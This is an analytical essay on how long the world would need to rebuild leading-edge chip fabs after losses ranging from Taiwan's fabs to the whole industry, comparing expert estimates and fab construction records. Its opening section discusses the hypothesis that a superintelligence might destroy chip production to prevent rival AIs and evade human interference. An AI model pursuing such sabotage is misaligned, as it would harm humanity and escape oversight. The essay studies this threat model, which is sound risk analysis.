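# How long it would take to rebuild leading-edge chipmaking after its loss

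## What is lost when leading-edge chipmaking is lost

Leading-edge chipmaking is the mass production of the most advanced computer chips. In 2026 those are roughly the chips sold as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, including the ones that train and run large AI models. They come from a small number of factories, called fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) runs most of them, and Samsung and Intel run nearly all the rest. All three print their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A war, an earthquake or a deliberate shutdown could therefore take away much of the world's supply at once, and it is unclear how long replacing it would take.

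The time needed to rebuild chipmaking matters to AI risk because a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) might destroy the industry to prevent a rival. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might endanger the first, which would give the first a motive to stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the same motive among the ways AI could lead to human extinction. Both discuss killing people, but taking away the means of building a rival would serve the same end. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) argues that AI progress would halt without advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, because it now depends on enormous spending on hardware. That essay proposes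 an international agreement among governments, with compensation for the companies, and does not discuss a hostile AI, but its reasoning would also apply if an AI destroyed the supply chain. The AI's gain would depend on how long the loss lasted, since two years without new chips would delay a rival and several decades might rule one out.

There are reasons to doubt that an AI would want to end chip production. The research group AI Impacts points out that AI systems depend on the same supply chain as other computers, and that graphics processors, which do most AI work, last about five to seven years. An AI that ended chip production before it could make its own chips would be unable to replace its hardware as it wore out. Whoever held the chips already in data centres could, however, keep using them for years. In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a very powerful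 AI could protect itself from humanity with trivial effort, so fear of human interference is a more plausible motive for a weak AI. Soares thinks that policing clever people who are trying to evade the police is harder than that. If Christiano is right, the motive is strongest in an AI that is probably also too weak to run a chip industry, and a long gap in production would hurt that kind of AI most.

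### From wafer to chip

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across. Machines build the chips layer by layer, repeating a few operations many times. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of material, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. Lithography then prints the circuit pattern by using light to project a shrunken image of a mask, a plate that holds the design of one layer, onto the photoresist. A wash removes the areas the light has softened. An etching machine then blasts the wafer with charged chlorine or bromine gas, which carves the pattern into the material the photoresist no longer covers (Works in Progress, *The world's most complex machine*, 2026).

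At some layers the silicon also needs doping, the addition of impurities that change how it conducts. PCIM's *Introduction to semiconductor manufacturing* describes the common method, in which a machine accelerates ions into the wafer and heat treatment then repairs the damage to the crystal. At other layers, metals such as tungsten and copper fill the carved features and become wiring. Before the next film goes on, polishing machines grind the surface flat again, because the next image would blur on a bumpy one, and measuring instruments check the thickness of each film and how well each layer lines up with the one below. When the last layer is finished, testers probe every chip electrically, and other machines cut the wafer and package the chips that work.

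A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps of this kind. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* counts more than 500 stages over four to six months, including design software and final testing. Totals differ because people divide the work more or less finely. For example, SFA Oxford, a consultancy, lists making "spacers" as one step, though it takes at least two operations. One machine coats the area around the transistor's gate with an insulating film, and another etches the film back until only thin side walls remain.

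The number of steps matters because errors multiply. If each of a thousand steps leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips on a wafer undamaged, and errors are independent, only 37 per cent of the chips survive to the end. At 99.99 per cent per step, 90 per cent survive. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and a fab with poor yield can have every machine running and still make very few chips it can sell. The process also takes months, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait most of a season to see the effect on the finished chip. Fabs reduce this delay by testing short stretches of the sequence separately and running many experiments in parallel, but some faults show up only at the end.

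Chipmakers print leading-edge chips with two kinds of lithography. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, prints the most intricate layers. ASML expects chipmakers to need older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines alongside it for many years. The most capable DUV machines, known as immersion DUV, print with 193-nanometre light through a layer of water. They can reach finer detail by multipatterning, which means building one fine layer from several coarser printing or etching steps. On chips of the 7-nanometre generation, a single EUV cycle can replace three or four DUV cycles, according to Works in Progress.

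The industry calls such a generation a node. Node names are labels, not measurements of any part of the chip. For example, the EUV machines that ASML sells for the 3-nanometre node print features no smaller than 13 nanometres.

### What a working fab combines

A fab needs buildings, machines, materials and knowledge to make good chips. A disaster can destroy some of these and spare others, and each takes a different amount of time to restore.

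The factory building encloses a cleanroom. Nikon's *Fabricating high-precision, multifunctional semiconductors* explains that a speck of dust on the lens or the wafer can spoil the pattern. Workers therefore wear full-body suits, and filters constantly clean the air. Plants around the cleanroom supply very pure water, gases and steady electric power. The building and these plants are expensive, but construction firms in several countries know how to build them.

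The machines are harder to replace. Besides lithography, a fab needs specialised equipment for depositing, etching, implanting, polishing and measuring. The EUV lithography machine is the extreme case. It has over a hundred thousand components, and ASML buys most of them from other companies. Works in Progress counts more than five thousand companies in the supply chain. Losing ASML and its suppliers would therefore be a greater setback than losing only ASML's assembly halls. The most important suppliers are Zeiss, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers.

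Materials include wafers, photoresists, etching gases and acids, metals for the wiring, and masks. A fab uses up most of these continuously, so even a newly equipped fab stands idle if one chemical plant is gone. Each set of masks is also a physical copy of a chip's design, and a mask shop can write the masks again if the design files survive.

The remaining loss is knowledge, part of which is on paper or on disk. This includes the process recipe, the full set of steps and machine settings a fab uses to make a given kind of chip. In *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview, Dylan Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says engineers develop a recipe by turning the "knobs" on every tool in the sequence, such as the pressure in a deposition chamber, and looking at what happens to yield, speed and power use all at once. A recipe is the result of years of such trials. The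 recorded knowledge also includes the programs that run the tools and the measurements that show which settings failed. According to Patel, most fab equipment runs on Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, and the other guest, the video-maker Jon Y, added that engineers are afraid to touch it. Backups of these programs are of little use without computers old enough to run them.

The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. An etching specialist with thirty years' practice may see what is wrong with a wafer before being able to explain it. In the Patel interview, Jon Y passed on an account of how the United States lost its lead in etching without anything being destroyed. Masters had taught apprentices one at a time, and at some point the apprentices stopped coming and went to Taiwan instead. Works in Progress reports that an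 ASML engineer told the founder of a Chinese competitor that his company could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. Both stories are second-hand, and an ASML engineer has an obvious interest in discouraging a rival. But they agree with AI Impacts' general observation that outside organisations have found the industry's local expertise difficult to copy.

This knowledge is also scattered. Patel says that toolmakers do not know exactly how TSMC and Intel use their machines in production, and that the chipmakers do not know exactly how the toolmakers tuned them. According to *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, no individual TSMC employee could make an advanced chip without the rest of the company. So a few rescued experts, however brilliant, would not be enough to restart production. A better measure of what had survived would be how many specialisms still had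 a living practitioner, and whether those people could work in the same place.

### Four sizes of loss

"Losing chipmaking" can mean anything from losing one island's factories to losing an entire profession. The four cases below cover this range, from least to most severe.

| Size of loss | What is gone | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regional loss | The leading-edge fabs of one region | Other fabs, toolmakers and most skilled people |
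| Loss of all leading-edge fabs | Every such fab | Toolmakers and skilled people |
| Loss of fabs and toolmakers | Every such fab, and the makers of key machines | Skilled people and records |
| Loss of people too | All of the above, and most experienced engineers and technicians, who are dead or out of reach | Whatever records survive, and people without the experience |

After a regional loss, fabs elsewhere still make leading-edge chips. New staff can train in those fabs, and engineers can compare a new production line with one that works. But each company's recipes are secret and fitted to its own machines. If the region was Taiwan, a surviving Samsung or Intel fab could not immediately start making TSMC's chips. Customers would have to redesign their chips for another company's process, or TSMC's surviving engineers would have to set up TSMC's process again.

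When all leading-edge fabs are gone, engineers have no working example to copy. They still have their records and memories, and they can order new machines, but they have to make the whole process sequence work again from the first wafer. How much time this adds depends on how closely the new machines match the old ones, since a setting that was right for one chamber may be slightly wrong for its replacement.

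If the toolmakers are lost too, somebody must rebuild the factories that make lenses, lasers and vacuum systems, and then the machines themselves, before any new fab can print fine patterns. Older fabs and machines may survive and shorten the wait, since immersion DUV with multipatterning can do some of what EUV does. If most of the experienced people are also gone, newcomers would have to recover their tacit knowledge by trial and error, guided by documents written for people who already knew the trade.

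### Three finishing lines

Estimates of recovery time also differ in what they count as recovery. The earliest possible milestone is the first working chips, when a new production line makes a wafer with at least some chips that work as designed. This shows that the manufacturing process basically works, though the chips may be prohibitively expensive.

Commercial yield comes later, when each wafer produces enough working chips for the fab to sell them at a price customers will pay. For example, a wafer with room for 60 large AI chips produces 6 working chips at a yield of 10 per cent and 48 at 80 per cent, with nearly the same machine time and materials. The process must also pass qualification, the tests that show it is stable enough for commercial production, before regular sales begin.

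The last milestone is reached when the world again makes as many good leading-edge chips as it did before the loss. One excellent fab would not be enough if there used to be ten.

An invented case shows how far apart the three can be. Ten fabs are lost, and the first replacement makes its first working chips three years later. Its ramp, the period in which a new fab raises output and yield to planned levels, takes another three years, so it reaches commercial yield in year six. Toolmakers can equip only one fab a year, so the tenth fab makes its first chips in year twelve and, if it ramps as slowly as the first, reaches full production in year fifteen. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event and still give recovery times of three and fifteen years. Engineers would probably use lessons from the first fab to ramp the later ones faster, but even if each of those ramps took only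 one year, the last would finish in year thirteen.

EUV machines also existed years before chipmakers could run a business on them. ASML began shipping prototypes to a Belgian research centre in 2006, but Works in Progress describes them as commercially useless, slow and prone to breaking down, and dates the technology's commercial success to 2018, twelve years later.

The first working chips would matter little to an AI that feared a rival, or to governments that had agreed to stop AI development, because a pilot line with poor yield would take a very long time to produce enough chips for one of the largest training runs. At the time of the interview with Patel, those runs were moving to clusters of about 100,000 graphics processors. However, a return to the former production volume may be too strict a test of recovery. Developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation,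 and a government that wanted one powerful AI system badly enough could devote every chip from the first rebuilt fab to it.

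## Expert estimates of the time to rebuild

Published estimates of recovery time range from three years to about fifteen. Most concern a regional loss, in which Taiwan's fabs are permanently gone. Few estimates are longer than a couple of sentences, and they usually appear in works about trade or war, so readers often have to infer what the forecaster assumed was lost and what would count as replacing it.

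### Three years for new capacity

The lowest estimate comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a joint study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. The study considers a permanent halt at Taiwan's foundries, the fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. It says that building enough capacity elsewhere could take "a minimum of three years and $350 billion of investment" and that the effort would be unprecedented.

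The estimate covers the time needed to replace capacity, meaning fabs with machines in them. It excludes the time those fabs would need to reach a good yield, and it doesn't specify who would run them. The loss it assumes is broad, though, because it includes older kinds of chips. According to the study, Taiwan had 20 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019, and 92 per cent of the capacity for logic chips (those that compute rather than store data) below 10 nanometres.

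By June 2021, a US government review of supply chains had adopted the industry's estimate. According to Taipei Times (2021), the review found that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years and cost $350 billion, though the reported figures were not described as a "minimum".

The industry also wanted public incentives to build fabs in the United States, which SIA and BCG request in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, SIA's summary of the study. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* cites an earlier calculation that a $50 billion programme would lead to 19 new American fabs over ten years, twice as many as without it. It is hard to tell which way this interest would bias the estimate, because a long recovery makes the loss of Taiwan more frightening, while a short one makes building the fabs elsewhere look feasible.

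### At least five years

The historian Chris Miller gave a longer estimate in *Chip War* (2022), writing that rebuilding the lost capacity after a disaster in Taiwan would take "at least half a decade" (quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*). Unlike BCG and SIA, he gives reasons. New fabs need trained staff, who would be scarce unless many TSMC employees could leave Taiwan. The fabs also need machines, whose makers need chips. During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials announced delays because they could not buy enough semiconductors. By Miller's count, Taiwan makes 37 per cent of the world's logic chips, so losing that supply would cause a far worse shortage.

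Toolmakers depend on chips, but this dependence may be easier to break than it sounds. Dylan Patel has pointed out that lithography machines do not use very advanced chips. In 2021 toolmakers had to compete for supplies with makers of cars and computers, but in an emergency a government could give them priority. The shortage would probably slow them for a while but not stop them. Parts that only a Taiwanese fab makes would be harder to replace, because somebody would have to redesign the tool around a substitute.

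The required spending is a better reason to prefer Miller's estimate of five years to BCG and SIA's estimate of three. Spending $350 billion over three years would require about $117 billion a year. Miller put the entire chip industry's capital spending at over $100 billion a year. Even if TSMC's budget went into the replacement fabs, companies would immediately have to raise worldwide spending on chip plants enormously, and toolmakers would have to raise deliveries to match.

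The estimated cost also looks low. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle from February 2026, reports a forecast by the industry association SEMI that the United States will spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and raise its capacity by half. The country makes about a tenth of the world's chips, so the $200 billion would add roughly 5 per cent of world capacity. At that price, replacing Taiwan's 20 per cent would cost about $800 billion. BCG and SIA put the ten-year costs of American fabs 25 to 50 per cent above those in Asia, but even after removing a 50 per cent premium, the total exceeds $500 billion. This comparison is crude because it assumes that old and advanced capacity cost the same.

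Two news outlets give similar times with less support. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) says replacing TSMC's output would take at least five to seven years, but gives no calculation. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* says a single advanced fab would take three to five years to start operating if labour, materials and equipment were all available. It also says it is doubtful that anyone could ever fill the gap Taiwan would leave. Its range for one fab includes the three-year BCG and SIA figure for the whole island, so three years would be enough only if builders started nearly every replacement fab at the same time and none waited for tools.

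Other sources give no number. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors*, a 2023 report written with the Project 2049 Institute, calls it nearly impossible to replace Taiwan-made chips even over several years. The council promotes trade between the two countries, so it has an interest in Taiwan seeming indispensable. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022) describes a war game whose organisers thought that matching Taiwanese expertise was years away, if it was possible at all.

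### With and without Taiwan's engineers

Much depends on whether the engineers survive and can work elsewhere. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview of March 2026, the interviewer asked Patel how much of the danger would disappear if there were a plan to fly every TSMC process engineer out of Taiwan. Patel assumed that the engineers would escape but the fabs would not survive. TSMC would then still know how to make its chips, but it would have to rebuild everything in Arizona or elsewhere, which he expected to take "a long time".

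Patel estimated how much new AI computing the world could add each year during the rebuilding, but not how many years it would take. The industry measures this computing by the electricity it draws. He expected the world to add hundreds of gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. Without Taiwan, he thought Intel and Samsung might add 10 or 20 gigawatts a year.

Patel called that "nothing". It is very little compared with the growth he expected, but large relative to what AI companies had when he spoke. He estimated that America would add about 20 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic were each using 2 to 2.5 gigawatts. Each year, even 10 gigawatts of new capacity would be at least four times what either company had, on top of the chips already in data centres. Phone and computer makers would compete for the same fabs, so AI developers might get less.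 Still, an AI that wanted to prevent a rival from emerging would gain little from the loss of Taiwan alone.

Eric Breckenfeld, then the SIA's director of technology policy, described the unfavourable case in a 2022 discussion published by the newsletter writer Jordan Schneider. Companies would start building fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea, and he thought "a few years" was an optimistic estimate for this. The new fabs might then fail to reach good yields, because TSMC guards the knowledge behind its own. If Taiwan's engineers were also out of reach, others would have to work it out again, which would leave the world "a decade behind, at least". He added that even if somebody could build a fab in three years, it would not be running at capacity by then without the Taiwanese engineers. His remarks help explain the estimate that the SIA itself had made the year before.

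"A decade behind" may mean that recovery would take ten years, or that the surviving industry could make only the kind of chips TSMC made ten years earlier. In the second case, engineers who know that a process works, and roughly how, might catch up in less than ten years.

Hassan Khan, who took part in the same discussion and holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy, expected some of the expertise to leave Taiwan. Many people who work for suppliers there are from other countries, and he thought they would take their skills to fabs elsewhere after a delay. TSMC has also moved some of its knowledge abroad since 2022. Mickle reports that its Arizona plant has made an AI chip for Nvidia, and staff there could presumably teach others.

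Schneider's own estimate is the longest. He wrote that if Taiwan's chip industry were destroyed, world production would fall to the levels of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, he wrote, and regaining the engineering know-how would take decades. His argument covers more than the loss of TSMC, because Taiwanese companies also supply materials and other inputs to fabs elsewhere, and he held that Samsung and Intel could not make chips without them.

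There is evidence for part of this. According to Mickle, the Nvidia chip from Arizona had to travel to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins it to other chips. But Schneider says only that replacing the missing inputs would take "years", and a chemical plant or a packaging line is a much smaller undertaking than a leading-edge fab. The US-Taiwan Business Council notes that several Taiwanese materials suppliers are already setting up large facilities in Arizona. Dependence on Taiwanese inputs could well explain a deep initial fall in production, but not why the fall would last 15 years.

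### Costs without dates

Governments and economists have studied the loss of Taiwan in detail, but mainly to estimate its cost. Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a halt at TSMC would cost the world between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year "for the first few years", according to Reuters. She evidently expected the loss to last for years, but did not say when it would end.

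Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year. That is far above Haines's figure, partly because it includes a financial shock and the collapse of trade between the two countries. The economists thought the fighting might last a few months but used a full year for simplicity. Mickle describes a confidential 2022 report for the SIA in which the consultancy McKinsey found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 per cent, and that many large technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. ITIF (2025) cites a US International Trade Commission working paper that estimates a 59 per cent rise in American logic chip prices.

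If the world loses even $600 billion a year, replacement fabs costing $800 billion would pay for themselves in less than a year and a half. Governments would have strong reason to fund them, so the speed of rebuilding would depend mostly on the availability of machines and people.

Chipmaking could also stop without any damage to the fabs. USCC's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), by a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that China probably could not keep TSMC's plants running even if it captured them intact, because they need specialised inputs that are each made by a single supplier in the United States, Japan or another country. Recovery might then be quick if the suppliers came back, a possibility that none of the estimates above includes.

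### What the forecasters disagree about

Sorting the estimates by what each forecaster took to be lost removes much of the conflict between them.

| Loss assumed | Forecaster | Finishing line | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional loss; engineers not mentioned | BCG and SIA, 2021 | Equal capacity elsewhere | At least 3 years |
| Regional loss; engineers hard to move elsewhere | Invezz, 2026 | Equal output elsewhere | At least 5 to 7 years |
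| Regional loss; trained staff scarce, toolmakers short of chips | Miller, 2022 | Lost capacity rebuilt | At least 5 years |
| Regional loss; engineers evacuated | Patel, 2026 | TSMC's capacity rebuilt | "A long time"; 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI computing a year meanwhile |
| Regional loss; Taiwan's engineers out of reach | Breckenfeld, 2022 | Unclear, perhaps matching TSMC | At least 10 years |
| Regional loss; Taiwanese suppliers and know-how gone too | Schneider, 2022 | World production recovers | Perhaps 15 years |
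| All leading-edge fabs, or toolmakers, or most skilled people worldwide | None of the above | – | – |

Most of these estimates are minimums, so a fifteen-year recovery would be consistent with those of BCG and SIA, Miller, and Breckenfeld. Breckenfeld's minimum is twice Miller's, mainly because he assumes that none of Taiwan's engineers would be available.

Forecasters also disagree about how much the rest of the world can make. BCG and SIA gave Taiwan 92 per cent of the most advanced logic capacity. Other countries would have to multiply their 8 per cent more than twelvefold to restore the old total. Bloomberg Economics, using capacity data for 2024, gives Taiwan 62 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so the remaining 38 per cent would have to grow to 2.6 times its size. The two estimates may use different definitions of "most advanced". Many people still use the higher figure or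 one close to it, such as Mickle's 90 per cent.

Schneider thinks that fabs outside Taiwan would mostly stop, whereas Patel expects Samsung and Intel to keep supplying AI chips. Bloomberg Economics' estimates fall between these views. In its blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics drops by 60 per cent. In its war scenario, where other countries also lose Taiwanese materials and packaging, as well as much of their shipping and trade with China, production outside China drops by 75 per cent. The first year could be nearly as bad as Schneider fears, but a quarter of production would continue, and fabs short of materials can restart when the materials arrive.

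The other open question is how fast toolmakers could expand. Replacing Taiwan's capacity in three years would require a very large increase in deliveries almost immediately. Neither BCG and SIA nor anyone else in the table says how many machines the new fabs would need or how many ASML could ship. Without those two numbers, nobody can tell from the evidence whether rebuilding would take five years or ten, even if every engineer survives.

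The estimates are also less independent than they look. The SIA co-published the three-year figure, employed Breckenfeld and commissioned the McKinsey report, and the US government review repeated the association's number. Patel's company sells research on chip bottlenecks to investors and to the industry. None of the forecasters gives a schedule of construction, tool deliveries, hiring and ramp-up that others could check. Recovery time is not yet a standard measure in this field. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Miller and Kim, a former chief economist of the US chip subsidy programme, discuss whether economic security should be judged by it.

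For losses beyond Taiwan's fabs, the estimates in the table are only lower limits. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade assumes that Samsung and Intel still have working fabs and that ASML can still send engineers to help start new ones. If every leading-edge fab were gone, the 10 or 20 gigawatts a year that Patel expects from the surviving fabs would fall to almost nothing.

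## Records of how long fabs take to build and start

Companies have built hundreds of fabs since 1990, so construction is the best-documented part of a recovery. One can work out from the recorded dates how long a company needs to go from bare ground to a running production line, and which parts of that time could be shortened in an emergency.

### Six hundred fabs in thirty years

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the dates of about 635 fabs from the industry database World Fab Forecast. On average, the fabs took 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. This figure excludes the time spent on permits and other preparations before construction and on the ramp after production starts.

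VerWey counted only greenfield fabs, which companies build on new sites, and left out the extensions that Samsung and TSMC often add to existing fabs. The sample also excludes projects that were abandoned or not yet producing by December 2020, so the true average is probably somewhat longer.

Most of the 635 were not leading-edge fabs. Every leading-edge fab in 2026 depends on EUV, which became a commercial success only in 2018, so very few fabs that opened by 2020 can have used it from the start. The average therefore describes simpler factories with fewer process steps. Size seems to matter less than one might expect, presumably because builders of a larger fab can put more crews to work at once. For the largest fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, VerWey found regional averages of 655 to 731 days.

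The average time to build and start a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, and the number of fabs it built rose from 14 in the 1990s to 95 in the 2010s.

VerWey attributes the American slowness partly to permits. These figures are a poor test of that because they leave out the time companies spent getting permits before construction. With only 22 fabs, a few stalled projects could also distort the average. Five fabs that each stood idle for three years would explain nearly the whole rise. Another possible cause is lack of practice, since American builders built less than a quarter as many new fabs as Chinese builders.

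### Why Taiwan builds faster

Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs, puts the time to get permits and build a fab at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The table compares Exyte's figures with VerWey's averages.

| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 (days) | Exyte: permits and design before construction (months) | Exyte: construction (months) |
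|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 6 | 13 |
| Europe (first column includes the Middle East) | 690 | 10 | 24 |
| China | 701 | – | – |
| United States (first column covers the Americas) | 736 | 14 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte covers Singapore and Malaysia) | 781 | 7 | 16 |

A fab in the United States takes eight months longer than one in Taiwan before construction starts and eleven months longer after it starts. Permits therefore account for less than half of the difference. Exyte attributes the rest to Taiwanese crews, who work round the clock, unlike American and European crews, and have built so many fabs that they know each step and can work from less detailed drawings.

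Exyte seems to stop counting when the building is ready, whereas VerWey counts until production starts. In Taiwan, Exyte's construction time of 13 months is eight or nine months shorter than VerWey's average of 654 days. That difference is a rough estimate of the time it takes to install the machines and get them working. The estimate is rough because VerWey's average covers thirty years of fabs, while Exyte's figures describe current practice.

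Southeast Asia is the slowest region in one source and the second fastest in the other. This may be partly because Singapore prepares sites in advance. VerWey describes industrial estates there that already have roads and power, and some that offer finished buildings with chilled water, bulk gases and protection against vibration. A government that expected to lose its supply of chips could also prepare sites in advance.

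### From bare ground to full output

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, illustrates the stages well because its fabs are at different ones at the end of 2026. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and has plans under way for six fabs, with more to follow.

The first stage is finding a site and getting permits. A fab needs ground that does not shake, about five million gallons of water a day and, at the leading edge, as much electricity as 50,000 homes. In the United States, getting permits can take longer than construction. VerWey cites a government count of 1,276 environmental impact statements, for projects of all kinds, which took an average of 4.5 years. Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessment, but a permit can still be the last thing a builder is waiting for. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* reports that TSMC started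 work on its third Arizona fab within hours of getting permission.

Builders then put up the shell, the outer building. Exyte estimates that a typical leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and 83,000 tons of steel. The structure costs $4 billion to $6 billion, out of more than $20 billion for the whole fab.

Builders fit out the cleanroom inside the shell and connect the utilities. A typical cleanroom covers 40,000 square metres and holds about 2,000 machines. Each machine needs around 50 connections for utilities such as power, water and gases, or 100,000 in all. Builders can finish some utilities after production starts. TSMC expects to finish its water-recycling plant in Arizona in 2028, more than three years after the first fab there started volume production.

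The third fab is expected to take about 28 months for these two stages together, four more than Exyte's American figure. TSMC broke ground on it at the end of April 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. Machines will start to arrive in September 2027, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. An earlier report, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), put their arrival before the end of 2026. Either the schedule slipped or the 2026 date was for the second fab.

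Installing the machines is itself a large job. A single EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. After installation, the fab must qualify the line and each customer's designs on it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

The second Arizona fab is now between these two stages. Builders finished the structure in 2025, and Chen reported in July 2026 that machines would start to arrive in the fourth quarter. Zhang (张), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, confirms that installation had begun by then and gives the third quarter of 2027 as the new target for volume production. Installation and qualification should therefore take roughly nine to twelve months, close to the gap between Exyte's and VerWey's figures for Taiwan.

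In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts". The total is three to five years. Wei was answering a question about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, and had some reason to stress how hard chipmaking is. But the range matches what has happened in Arizona.

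TSMC had been building in Arizona for about five years by July 2026, according to Chen, so work on the first fab began around 2021. That fab reached volume production in late 2024, between three and four years later. The second fab is taking longer. In December 2022, TSMC announced that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026 (TSMC 2022). It later delayed production to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027, and now aims for the third quarter of that year. If TSMC meets that target, the fab will have taken more than four and a half years from the start of construction to the start of production, not including the ramp-up.

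Much of that time had little to do with how fast people can build. TSMC had described construction as complete in April 2026, about six months before installation began. Focus Taiwan reports that Wei brought the date forward in January 2026 because American customers had asked for it. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei would not give a firm schedule for further Arizona fabs because it would depend on the market and demand. Companies normally build fabs when they expect to sell the chips and slow down when they don't, so the records overstate how long a fab has to take.

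TSMC builds fabs faster in Taiwan when demand is strong. Zhang reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and planned to start production there in the first half of 2028. This would be at most 20 months after the announcement, which is less than Wei's own minimum for building a fab. TSMC had probably begun some of the work before the announcement.

### A sample emergency schedule

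The table compares an ordinary American fab with an emergency one, for which a government wants a single leading-edge fab as quickly as possible and will pay whatever it costs. In the emergency case, the government has a site with water and power, the toolmakers still exist and deliver every machine on the day the cleanroom is ready, and a company with a working process and experienced staff runs the project.

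| Stage | Ordinary American fab | Emergency fab |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction | 14 months | 2 months |
| Shell, cleanroom and utilities | 24 months | 13 months |
| Machine installation and qualification | 11 months | 9 months |
| *Volume production begins* | *Month 49* | *Month 24* |
| Ramp | 12 to 24 months | 12 months |
| *Full output* | *Months 61 to 73* | *Month 36* |

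The first column combines Exyte's American figures, the second Arizona fab's schedule for installation and qualification, and Wei's estimate of the ramp. In the second column, the two months before construction are a guess, based on the assumption that the government waives the permits and the company reuses the drawings of an existing fab. The 13-month construction time is normal for Taiwan.

The emergency fab takes 22 months from the start of construction to production. VerWey's averages are between 21 and 22 months for Taiwan and about 19 for Japan. The emergency schedule is thus no faster than East Asian builders have routinely managed, though they were usually building simpler fabs. A government with wartime powers might beat this schedule by a few months.

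Money and round-the-clock work help most with construction. Thirteen months is about 9,500 hours, so completing 30 to 40 million worker-hours in that time would require 3,200 to 4,200 people on site day and night. With three shifts and no days off, that means roughly 10,000 to 13,000 workers. TSMC counted more than 10,000 construction workers on its first two Arizona fabs, so one such project is possible. Ten at once would need more than 100,000 workers, many of whom would never have built a cleanroom.

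If the disaster had struck Taiwan, the world's fastest fab builders might also be unavailable. At the normal American pace of construction, the emergency fab would start production in month 35 and reach full output in month 47. Round-the-clock shifts would recover some of the lost time, but crews elsewhere would need several projects to gain the experience that lets Taiwanese crews work from less detailed drawings.

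Qualification is much harder to speed up. Fabs already run day and night, so there are no idle hours to use. If a wafer takes about three months to go through the whole process, nine months allow three consecutive runs, and installation takes up part of that time. Wafers move somewhat faster through a nearly empty line because they do not have to queue. Running experiments in parallel does not help when engineers need the result of one run to plan the next. The ramp has the same limit, because engineers find and remove the causes of bad chips one after another.

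The best way to save time would be to install machines in an existing cleanroom instead of building a new one. On the same assumptions, a company with a suitable cleanroom would start production in month 9 and reach full output in month 21. TSMC already reuses equipment and space in normal times. It is converting machines in Tainan from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, and it plans to close two old fabs and use the space to support leading-edge work. After a regional loss, other companies could use space in their own older fabs or in buildings where machines had not yet been installed, as was the case at the second Arizona fab in the summer of 2026. Some old cleanrooms would be unsuitable because modern machines need high ceilings and floors that do not vibrate.

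The emergency fab in this schedule is producing after two years, so the three-year estimate by BCG and SIA, which left out the ramp, looks feasible for a single fab. The difficulty is building fabs everywhere at once. According to Zhang, TSMC alone had nearly 25 construction projects under way around the world in October 2026, so the industry can build on a large scale. But 13 of the factories in TSMC's plans are in Taiwan, where the company has its most experienced builders.

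### Machines and people for hire

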